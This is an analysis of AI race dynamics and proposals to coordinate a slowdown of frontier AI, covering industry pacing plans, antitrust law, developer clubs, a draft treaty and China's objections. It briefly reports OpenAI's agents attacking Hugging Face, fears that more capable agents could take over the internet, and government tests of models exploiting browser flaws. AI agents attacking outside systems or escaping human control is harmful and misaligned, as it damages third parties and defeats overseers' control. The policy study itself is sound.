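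A president can influence companies without a law. Nvidia's board reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, 11 days after he resigned in November, and Lau and colleagues report that Trump had lobbied the board directly. Influence like this depends on what the president wants, so it can't reassure Beijing for long.

The Chinese government probably has more control over its developers, but the evidence is thin. Wu (2025), writing in a Harvard law journal, cites the China scholar Sebastian Heilmann's description of how local officials can try out their own policies while top leaders decide which ones spread. Wu adds that the Communist Party treats AI as a strategic asset. This suggests that Beijing could order its companies to slow down but would be reluctant to. It doesn't show that Beijing would notice if a company or an ambitious local government quietly disobeyed.

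### Races by proxy in simulation games

Some earlier evidence on how the two levels interact comes from the role-playing game Intelligence Rising. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams played governments, such as the United States and China, and companies, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. They competed to develop AI that would change society as profoundly as farming or the steam engine did.

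In most games, the governments raced indirectly, by funding companies, buying their services or partnering with them. In a large minority of games, the governments raced each other directly, which often required nationalising the developers. The companies usually sided with their own government. They also tended to tell it that safety was a priority while neglecting safety internally.

Cooperation was rare unless a government imposed it. Nationalisation was easier for the Chinese teams and partnerships were easier for the American ones. Agreements to slow down didn't end mistrust, because deception was common. In one example move, Microsoft signs a treaty against advancing AI before safety research is complete, but keeps advancing it in secret.

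The danger was greatest when governments left the companies alone. American companies then had the best chance of winning, but they often failed to deal with safety, which sometimes provoked a violent response from China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say such attacks were more common when two American companies were racing each other and doing too little about safety. Rivalry between two American firms could therefore start a war that neither government had planned.

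In early trials, minor players, teams that could neither build advanced AI nor regulate it, had few options and rarely affected the outcome. This supports concentrating on countries that have developers, although minor players had fewer ways to cause trouble in the game than they do in the real world.

The findings are the shared recollections of three people who ran the games, not counts of coded events. The designers had also decided in advance that companies would race ahead unless governments acted, so that was an assumption rather than a finding. People who play a president for an afternoon may also take risks that a real president wouldn't.

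### American companies call for a slowdown

In 2026, several American companies tried to slow down without waiting for their government. Employees of AI companies had published an open letter on the subject in July. Amodei (2026) linked to it when he introduced the phrase "pacing the frontier" in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He said he wrote the essay because AI was starting to help build its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

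Amodei didn't propose to halt training. He wanted companies to leave enough time for safety work and for outsiders to check it, and thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check how it trains its models and whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
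2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The order of the steps reflects the two levels of players. The first step needs no agreement with a rival, the second needs one among firms, and the third needs one among states. But slowing down firms also conflicts with competition between states. Amodei wants to slow down without giving up the American lead, and he supports tight restrictions on chip sales to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If American companies slow down alone, their lead over China limits how much time they can gain.

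*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety: they trust each other, gain a lot if everyone cooperates, lose little if they cooperate and others don't, gain little by cheating, and all lose heavily if nobody cooperates. The plan could change some of these conditions but not others. Outside evaluators could build trust, and the attack on Hugging Face made the shared losses easier to imagine. But evaluators don't help a company that slows down and loses its customers to one that didn't.

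OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to adopt outside evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan. The commentator Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

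Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported. Withholding capabilities is a much weaker restraint than slowing research. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face incident were running on an internal OpenAI research model, according to the law firm Holland & Knight, so delaying its release wouldn't have prevented the attack. Withholding capabilities would also make it harder for rivals to see how far each company had got.

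Mark Zuckerberg of Meta declined to join, citing liability and competition. Microsoft didn't publicly accept the proposal either, although the head of its AI business, Mustafa Suleyman, defended regulation and called the industry's new caution responsible. Constantin (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*, notes that Zuckerberg's reasons closely matched a lawsuit that four consumers filed in San Francisco on 18 September.

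The plaintiffs accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, of illegally agreeing to improve their products more slowly. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) says the alleged victims are paying subscribers. The public replies to Amodei look like weak evidence of an agreement, since they set no limits. But a lawsuit is expensive for defendants even if they win, and the plaintiffs didn't sue Meta or Microsoft.

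Legal risk therefore makes staying out more attractive. In the earlier example with ten developers, each member gave up 3.5 by restraining itself, and a group needed at least four members to gain from restraint. If joining also carries an expected legal cost of 1, which holdouts avoid, the group needs at least five. If the legal cost is 2, it needs at least six.

### Why a promise to slow down may be illegal

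Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal without examining their effects, including agreements to fix prices or to restrict output solely to limit competition. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

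Holland & Knight explain that a court could see a pacing agreement as a restriction on output, because competitors would be limiting the quantity, quality or pace of what they produce. Amodei's second step could include limits on computing power, the structure of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI. It could also require a model that shows a dangerous ability to pass certain safety tests before its developer continues. If a court classed such an agreement as a plain restriction on output, Holland & Knight doubt that any safety argument would save it.

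A pacing agreement might also fail under the rule of reason. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society said that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the defence that competition itself was harmful, which is very close to the main argument for pacing.

A company can legally slow down on its own or in response to what it sees its rivals doing, as OpenAI and Anthropic provide for in the parts of their safety policies that depend on other developers. The legal risk begins when one company tells another, "I will slow down if you do." In the two-player game, such a promise is the obvious way for both players to move from racing to restraint.

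Two companies might match each other's pace just by watching each other, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Five or ten would probably have to talk, because even groups of four did not sustain collusion in the market experiments. Antitrust law can restrict such talks, so it is a bigger obstacle for a large group than for a pair.

### Safety or protection for the leaders?

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill, as Gold reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

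An exemption would have precedents. The US government often grants antitrust immunity to international airline alliances, whose members share revenue and coordinate how many flights they offer. Kallay (2025), an official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, explained in a speech that this would be illegal without immunity. In 2023, a federal court ordered American Airlines and JetBlue to end a domestic partnership that copied several features of these alliances.

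Antitrust officials are sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who said that AI companies don't need to coordinate to deliver safe products and that the law already allows genuine cooperation on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern.

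In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, because both players in the two-player game prefer joint restraint to joint racing even when AI poses no danger. Companies that spend heavily to keep up with each other would like a truce even if they thought their products were safe. Their support for a slowdown is therefore very weak evidence for a judge trying to assess the danger.

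But Kanter's argument works only if each company can make its own product safe and that is enough to protect the public. If one careless developer can cause a catastrophe for everybody, a safe product from Anthropic does not protect people from another company's unsafe one. The sceptics have a stronger case on sharing safety information. In 2014, federal agencies said that companies could generally exchange technical details of cyber threats, and similar guidance could cover tests for dangerous AI. Mondaq notes that the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

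The question was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection. An antitrust exemption would be easier to defend if it covered only the most capable models, required government approval of each limit and expired after a few years. It should also exclude any discussion of prices or customers. These conditions would leave companies less to gain from pretending to be sincere, though they wouldn't prove sincerity.

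A law that limits every developer would avoid most of the problem. A company that obeys it isn't agreeing to anything with its rivals, and Meta would have to obey it too. Critics object to the cost of compliance. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's later proposals "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't. A $10 million audit would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but all the revenue of one that earns $10 million. A threshold like the FRONTIER Act's would exempt most small developers, but it would also exempt any that makes a smaller model dangerous.

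### An accord that everyone could sign

Trump rejected the slowdown. He said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. Instead of limiting development, he and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Nvidia and Meta signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces much of the accord's text. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, have an internal team check these controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The companies also agree to meet and develop common standards.

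The accord creates no new legal duties, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). It also names no common auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. None of the accord's four main promises limits how fast a company may develop AI.

This is probably why Zuckerberg could sign the accord, which he called "a significant positive step". It makes each company responsible for its own technology, which fits his objection to coordination. Barrett found that every country joins a treaty only when there is little to gain from it, and the accord seems to follow this pattern. Still, if the outside audits are rigorous, they could build some of the trust between companies that a later agreement on pace would need.

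Trump's signature doesn't protect the companies from antitrust law if they discuss slowing down AI development at their meetings. In the *Socony-Vacuum* case of 1940, oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known about their scheme. The Supreme Court held that tacit approval from officials gave them no immunity.

The companies went further on 30 November. Amodei published his second essay, again rejecting a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable but outlining a law that would slow development. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote, according to Ya Libnan. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and Hassabis backed British prime minister Andy Burnham's proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control.

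One of Amodei's proposals would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. If a company produces a new generation every four months, this would stretch the cycle to six or seven months. If AI cut the cycle to one month, the wait would allow only three or four generations a year instead of twelve. The rule would therefore slow developers most if their models were improving fastest. But it would be hard to enforce, because inspectors would have to know which model had written a piece of code or suggested an experiment.

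### Merging the players

Developers that merge can no longer race each other. OpenAI promised something similar in its 2018 charter. If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it. OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It suggested that the promise might apply if the other project had a better than even chance of success within two years.

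Even if OpenAI still regards the promise as binding, it can decide for itself whether a rival is close enough and careful enough to trigger it. The promise doesn't apply while OpenAI is ahead. Helping the leader would end a race between two developers, but in a race among ten it would leave the other eight facing a stronger competitor, and they might speed up in response. An agreement between two companies to stop competing would probably raise the same antitrust questions as a pacing agreement.

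In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a single project for the whole world, a Multinational AGI Consortium with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban such work everywhere else. The consortium would have no rival to beat. It would also remove the unilateralist's curse, since no other developer could take a step that the consortium had judged too dangerous.

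Merging companies only within each country isn't clearly safer. Going from ten developers to two lowers the risk of disaster in the first example from *Racing to the Precipice* but raises it in Polborn's main example.

Governments may also mind losing more than companies do. Suppose ten companies each have an enmity of 0.2, meaning that each considers a rival's success a fifth as bad as a disaster. With a μ of 1, the formula from *Racing to the Precipice* gives a risk of 50 per cent. The risk is the same for two national projects that consider defeat as bad as a disaster. In this case, nationalising the companies would concentrate a great deal of power without reducing the risk.

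A single world project would concentrate power even more. Katzke and Futerman warned that whoever directs a superintelligence would be too powerful for democratic checks, and a world project would have no competitor to limit its directors. In Polborn's example, merging the last two projects removes a 6.7 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the merged project's directors were more than 6.7 per cent likely to abuse it with equally terrible results, the merger would do more harm than good.

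States would therefore want guarantees before they joined. After years of running their simulations, Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that an agreement protecting the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments was critical to success. One possible guarantee is to let any major member veto a training run. A deadlock would at least be safe, because a veto in a joint project blocks development, whereas a veto in a treaty can block restraint.

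A joint project would stay safe only while its members remained in it. A government tired of vetoes could leave and start racing again with everything it had learned from the others. Theft of models or secret methods was one of the most common events in the simulation games, and a former partner would already have them without needing to steal them.

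## Can a small club of leading developers hold back alone?

A single world project would require every government to give up its own developers. A club needs much less agreement, because only a few leading developers have to hold back together, even if the rest don't join. In the earlier example with ten developers, four members were enough to make restraint worthwhile. But the outsiders in that example never overtook the members, and real outsiders might do so within a year.

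### Why a few members might be enough

Few developers can build a frontier system. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many AI tests into a single index. If the leading firms hold back, the others need time before they can advance the frontier.

The hardware comes from even fewer companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier systems, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Governments that control exports of these chips and machines can slow down a developer that hasn't agreed to hold back.

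A small club can also bargain faster. Two members have one relationship to manage, four have six and twenty have 190. AI rules need frequent updates because better methods keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that this requirement falls about threefold a year. A limit on computation would therefore have to fall by about two-thirds every year to hold capability steady. The draft keeps the number of parties that must approve such changes as low as possible.

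### How long the lead lasts

Suppose outsiders lag by L months, meaning their best system today is as good as the world's best was L months ago. After the club forms, outsiders advance at a fraction f of the frontier's old pace and the club at a fraction g. Each month the gap shrinks by f − g months of progress at the old pace, so outsiders catch up after L/(f − g) months.

If outsiders are 4 months behind and move at half the old pace, a club that stops completely keeps its lead for 4/0.5 = 8 months. A club that continues at a quarter of the old pace keeps its lead for 4/(0.5 − 0.25) = 16 months. If the outsiders move no faster than the club, they never catch up. These figures are illustrative, and the next table extends them to longer lags.

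| Outsiders' lag | Outsiders keep the old pace, club stops | Outsiders at half pace, club stops | Outsiders at half pace, club at quarter pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 24 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

The last column looks better than it is, because the club's own systems keep improving. In the top row, those systems gain 4 months of progress by month 16, so the frontier is then 12 months behind where it would have been. With a complete stop, the frontier is 8 months behind when the outsiders catch up.

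The date when anyone first reaches a dangerous level of capability matters more for safety. Suppose the frontier would have reached that level in six months at the old pace. Outsiders with a 4-month lag have ten months' worth of progress to make, so they need 20 months at half pace. If the club stops completely, it therefore postpones the danger by 14 months. Slowing to a quarter of the old pace would postpone it just as long, because the club would need 24 months to reach that level and the outsiders would still get there first.

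But if the dangerous level is two months behind today's frontier, the club has already passed it, and the outsiders will reach it in four months no matter how slowly the club moves. The club can then delay them only by reducing f.

Controls on outsiders also determine how much a club can slow down without losing its lead. If it can hold outsiders to a quarter of their old pace, it can slow to a quarter of its own and stay ahead.

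### How far behind the followers are

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI also reports that the best open-weight models have trailed closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimates that open models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Kimi K3 is a large open-weight model that the Chinese firm Moonshot AI released in July 2026. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz's best guess is that the model was six months behind, and at least four.

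These estimates depend heavily on the method. Scores jump from one model release to the next, so a follower's model rarely matches an earlier leader's score exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 explains that one can compare the follower's model with the frontier model that scored just above or just below it, or fit a smooth trend to each group.

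Epoch AI's figures for open-weight models give two different estimates of how far they trail the frontier. They were four months behind on average, but they were also 8 points behind on the index, which is almost seven months at the 14 points a year that Epoch finds the frontier has advanced since September 2024. If a club with that lead stopped and outsiders moved at half pace, they would catch up in 8 months by the first estimate and nearly 14 by the second.

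Models with similar scores can still be several months apart. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's *AI Index* found a gap of 2.7 per cent between the top American and Chinese models. All these comparisons also leave out unreleased models.

The lag in dangerous skills may be different again, and a model well behind the leaders can still do harm. British and American government testers asked Kimi K3 and leading US models to exploit 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, with the US models' outer safeguards switched off. The US models gained full control of the target in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none, The Decoder reports. But Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts. The testers concluded that, given initial access, it could attack small and poorly defended companies on its own.

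### What happens to followers when leaders stop

A follower that has kept up by learning from the leaders may slow down when they stop. One way to learn from them is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. After the release of Kimi K3, White House officials publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, according to the Center for American Progress' 2026 report *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*. Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Anthropic's Claude explains part of Kimi K3's ability, but nowhere near all of it.

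Copying helps a follower approach a leader but not overtake it, so f should fall as the gap closes. Suppose a follower with a 4-month lag can close the first three months of the gap at the full old pace by copying, but must close the last month alone at a quarter of that pace. The first part takes three months and the second takes four, so it catches up after seven months instead of four. Nobody seems to have measured how fast Chinese developers would move without American models to learn from, so the half pace in the table is a guess.

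Followers also need chips. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they identified, and China about 15 per cent. Their data covered only a fraction of the world's capacity, and the shares may have changed since.

American policy has pushed f in both directions. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the Commerce Department reportedly cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to ORF Middle East, a research institute. The November rule on chips that Chinese firms use abroad pushed the other way by requiring licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule exempts companies with headquarters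 in the United States. In the same week, Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's better Blackwell chips in two or three years. If a club were still holding back by then, those sales would speed up its followers.

Strict controls can have the same effect in the long run, because a ban on foreign chips lowers f at first but gives Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers. ORF Middle East notes that Huawei's AI chips were gaining ground in China and that developers such as DeepSeek were turning to domestic hardware before the H200 sales interrupted the shift.

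Outsiders could also speed up by hiring the club's former staff. MIRI's researchers estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research. If a pause led members to lay off even a few hundred of them, an outsider could hire a large team that already knew how the leading systems worked.

### Whose lag counts

A club loses its lead when the closest outsider catches up. If only some American firms join, that outsider may be another American firm. Meta stayed out of the 2026 attempt, and restrictions on chip sales to China don't slow it. A US-only club can therefore rely on its full lead over China only if the government binds every American developer.

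MIRI's researchers think a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They expect an agreement between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, to last a couple of years. The table lists both estimates as lags because the researchers seem to assume that outsiders would continue at their previous pace.

| Members | Closest outsider | Time if outsiders keep the old pace | Time if they move at half pace |
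|---|---|---|---|
| All US developers | A Chinese firm | about 6 months | about 12 months |
| All US and Chinese developers | A developer in a third country | about 2 years | about 4 years |
| The United States, China and most other countries | Whoever still refuses | longer, but nobody knows how long | longer still |

China makes the largest difference because its developers are the closest behind the leaders. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* calls a slowdown confined to American labs a "unilateral handicap". The United States could reduce that handicap by tightening its chip controls, but that would make China less willing to join later.

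A third country may be worth recruiting even if it has no frontier developer. Adding a distant follower does little to lengthen L, but the Netherlands and Taiwan control equipment that every follower needs, so their membership could lower f for every developer outside the club.

### Making it costly to stay out

Refusing to sell chips is the most direct penalty, because it slows the outsider and gives it a reason to join. Refusing access to AI models is easier to reverse. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) describes how the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign access to its most advanced model, Mythos, and to Fable, a more limited public version. Less than two weeks earlier, the company had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. The government later lifted the ban.

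A club's threat to withhold its models works poorly if outsiders have a good substitute. American models' share of the text processed through OpenRouter fell from around 70 to around 30 per cent in a year, according to The Brussels Times. Cheap Chinese models took much of the difference. The figure measures volume rather than spending, and American firms still dominate the expensive end of the market. But a US-only club that withheld its models would send many customers to Chinese developers. A US–China club could withhold nearly all the best models, except for open-weight ones that people had already downloaded.

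Members can also reward outsiders for joining. MIRI's draft mentions such rewards as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A country with no frontier developer might value a guaranteed supply of existing models more than the right to build new ones. After the June ban, it would want a guarantee that no single member could cut off that supply.

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a much broader trade penalty, in which countries with a common minimum carbon price would put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries without one. In his model, climate agreements without penalties collapse because of free riding, while modest tariffs draw many countries into the club if the required carbon price isn't too high. The tariff only needs to make staying out cost more than joining, whether or not it matches the harm an outsider causes.

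The earlier example with ten developers shows how such a club can grow. A developer that joined lost 3.5 and gained 1 directly, for a net loss of 2.5. Suppose that each member imposes a penalty of 0.6 on every outsider, without losing anything itself. Four members can impose only 2.4 on each outsider, slightly less than the 2.5 a fifth would lose by joining. But if they offer the fifth slightly more than 0.1 to join, the five can then impose 3.0, and each of the remaining five developers gains by joining.

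A real penalty may also hurt the club. China, for example, dominates the processing of rare earths and could restrict exports in return. A government that expects AI to decide its military future may also keep racing despite a tariff that would have changed its climate policy. Trade penalties therefore seem best suited to countries that depend heavily on trade and have little stake in racing.

Incentives in the American market currently work partly against such a club. The Center for American Progress reported in September 2026 that the Trump administration was informally licensing American frontier models but exempting Chinese open-weight ones. The club's closest foreign competitors therefore faced lighter rules in that market than its potential members did.

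### How two rivals limited the spread of nuclear weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to limit the spread of nuclear weapons even while they aimed thousands of their own at each other. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, describes nonproliferation as one of the adversaries' shared interests and sees frontier AI safety as a modern equivalent. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the superpowers colluded to keep nuclear weapons from other states, including their own allies.

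The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their nuclear weapons programmes in the 1970s and 1980s. In August 1977, the Soviet Union warned the United States that South Africa appeared to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. Western governments put pressure on South Africa, and the test didn't take place.

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven main exporters of nuclear technology, including the Soviet Union, then began meeting in London to agree on what they would sell and on what conditions. Their club became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members.

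It didn't stop every determined outsider. South Africa built six bombs, which it later dismantled. Pakistan used centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands, along with parts from European companies, to help build the bombs it tested in 1998. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and that North Korea is the only state to have used the treaty's withdrawal clause. Many governments do not recognise that withdrawal.

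Even so, President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and there are nine today. Many governments never wanted a bomb, and others felt safe under an ally's protection, but the superpowers and the exporters also made the bomb slower and more expensive to get. Pakistan started its programme in 1972 and first tested a bomb 26 years later, although it could probably have built one in the 1980s.

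India's later treatment shows how a club can end up rewarding a large holdout. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group allowed its members to sell India civilian nuclear technology, although India had still not signed the treaty. The United States lobbied hard for the exception because it wanted closer relations with India. An AI club might make a similar exception for a country with a large market, especially if its members were competing for that country's support.

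The comparison with nuclear weapons makes an AI club look more promising than it is. The superpowers could oppose proliferation while keeping their own bombs, but an AI club has to restrain its own members too. If the United States and China blocked every other developer but kept racing each other, they would have fewer rivals but face the same danger from their own systems. The time scales also differ, since delays of 20 years were common in nuclear weapons, while a follower in AI may be only months behind.

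### A treaty with two powers in charge

MIRI's draft treaty aims to cover the world and would let any country join, but a small Executive Council would govern it. The United States and China would be the council's first members, and they could later admit other states to the council if those states had significant power or specific leverage over AI development.

The central rule would limit the computation used to train a model. A training run above 10²⁴ calculations would be illegal, and a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, so repeating that run would be illegal. The researchers chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much computation makes a system dangerous.

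Under the draft, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored site. In 2025, 16 such chips cost about $500,000. At half of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, they would take roughly four years to perform 10²⁴ calculations, so a small hidden cluster is not an immediate threat. But if the computation needed to train a model of a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, then three years later the same chips could produce an equally capable model in less than two months. The draft therefore also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the rules impossible to verify.

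Members would start by restricting outsiders' access to chips and chipmaking equipment, and could add economic sanctions and visa bans. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, they could act to disrupt the project. The draft compares this with earlier interventions against illegal weapons programmes. Disruption would be much more dangerous if the outsider had nuclear weapons, as Russia and several other possible holdouts do.

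The researchers expect that a coalition led by the United States and China would attract nearly every other country. This is plausible for countries that depend on both powers for trade, chips and security. The prediction also assumes that the two leaders stay committed to imposing the penalties together, possibly for decades. If one of them offered chips to an outsider in return for a military base, the other would have to decide whether to punish its partner.

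The draft says the political will for the treaty doesn't yet exist and proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. It also acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead under the treaty. The United States would therefore sacrifice much more in a US–China club than in a club of only American firms, though the US–China club could last longer.

### When an outsider gets close

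Finke considers a less controlled world in which the NATO countries and China have agreed to limit the computation used in training, but some countries outside the agreement still have a limited ability to build frontier AI. Members can't switch off each other's chips, and they may not be able to detect an outsider's new data centre in advance.

Finke proposes that members should be able to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which an outsider that was far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free of the agreement by the time the outsider finished.

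The notice period works only if members see the construction early. If they notice it after two months, the outsider's data centre will be ready two months before they can exceed the limit. The outsider would still have to train its model, though, while members may already have suitable data centres. However, a longer notice period would give everyone more time to persuade the outsider to stop. Finke's four-month period is shorter than those in most of the 86 international agreements examined in earlier research.

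A withdrawal clause may reassure a government that worries about outsiders, but it also helps a government that wants to leave for other reasons. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia in 2002. President George W. Bush cited the risk of missile attacks by terrorists or hostile states outside the treaty. Finke notes that the treaty's withdrawal clause, like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, led to disputes, and wouldn't recommend such a clause in an AI agreement if no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier.

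Good chip controls would reduce members' need to leave. They would make it harder for the outsider in Finke's scenario to get enough chips, and tracking sales would give members an earlier warning if it did. Members could also agree to raise the limit only as far as the outsider's demonstrated capacity, which would be less drastic than leaving.

Finke would have the whole agreement end after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose the conditions for raising the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. An end date might make a cautious government more willing to join. But as that date approached, developers might stockpile chips and prepare large training runs so they could race as soon as the limit expired.

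### Why China objects

Chinese state media saw the American firms' proposal as a way for those firms to preserve their lead. Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). China Daily compared the firms to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*.

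Both newspapers serve a government with an interest in discrediting American restrictions, but the objection has substance. Amodei wants tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation along with the slowdown. If China accepted a common speed limit under those conditions, it could be stuck in second place. The Brussels Times adds that China is closing the gap and building electricity supplies much faster than the United States, so a limit would constrain China just as these advantages began to matter.

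The Chinese government doesn't reject the danger. On 14 September, the day of China Daily's editorial, an official standards body published an AI safety framework in which it warned of AI improving itself and asked whether AI's development might exceed human control. Chinese leaders may also worry more about an accident at an American company than at a Chinese one. The Center for American Progress suggests this gives them a selfish reason to discuss a slowdown.

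State television listed two conditions before the first talks on AI in September. Washington should distinguish genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and it should show that its rules also bind American companies. According to the Center for American Progress, the United States had already partly met the second condition, since state officials were investigating OpenAI and Illinois had passed a law requiring independent audits from 2028. Separating security from competition would be harder because the same chips and models serve both.

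Treasury Secretary Bessent gave the opposite reason for refusing a slowdown. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said on 8 September. Six days later, the Chinese press complained that the American proposal excluded China. Neither side had yet offered the other equal terms. Such an offer would have to include rules for chips and distillation as well as a limit on the pace of development, or China would be right to see it as freezing China in its current position.

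A US–China club could also agree to something weaker than a limit on capabilities. The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* argues that neither government wants powerful cyber tools to reach criminals, although both would like to have them. That shared interest could support joint controls on who gets the most dangerous systems, but it wouldn't make the two powers build those systems more slowly.

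### What middle powers can demand

Countries outside the United States and China object both to a club of those two and to one led by American firms. In September 2026, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union called for mandatory testing of frontier models, common standards and international reporting of serious incidents. They also suggested a UN body that could verify compliance. Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were among the countries represented, but neither the United States nor China signed, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026).

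The Tribune also objects that a private channel between Washington and Beijing gives no one else a way to check what they have agreed. A third country would share the consequences of a loss of control but would have to trust both powers to report their own failures. It might suspect them of using safety as an excuse to keep the technology for themselves, particularly if the rules stopped others from training models that the two powers already had.

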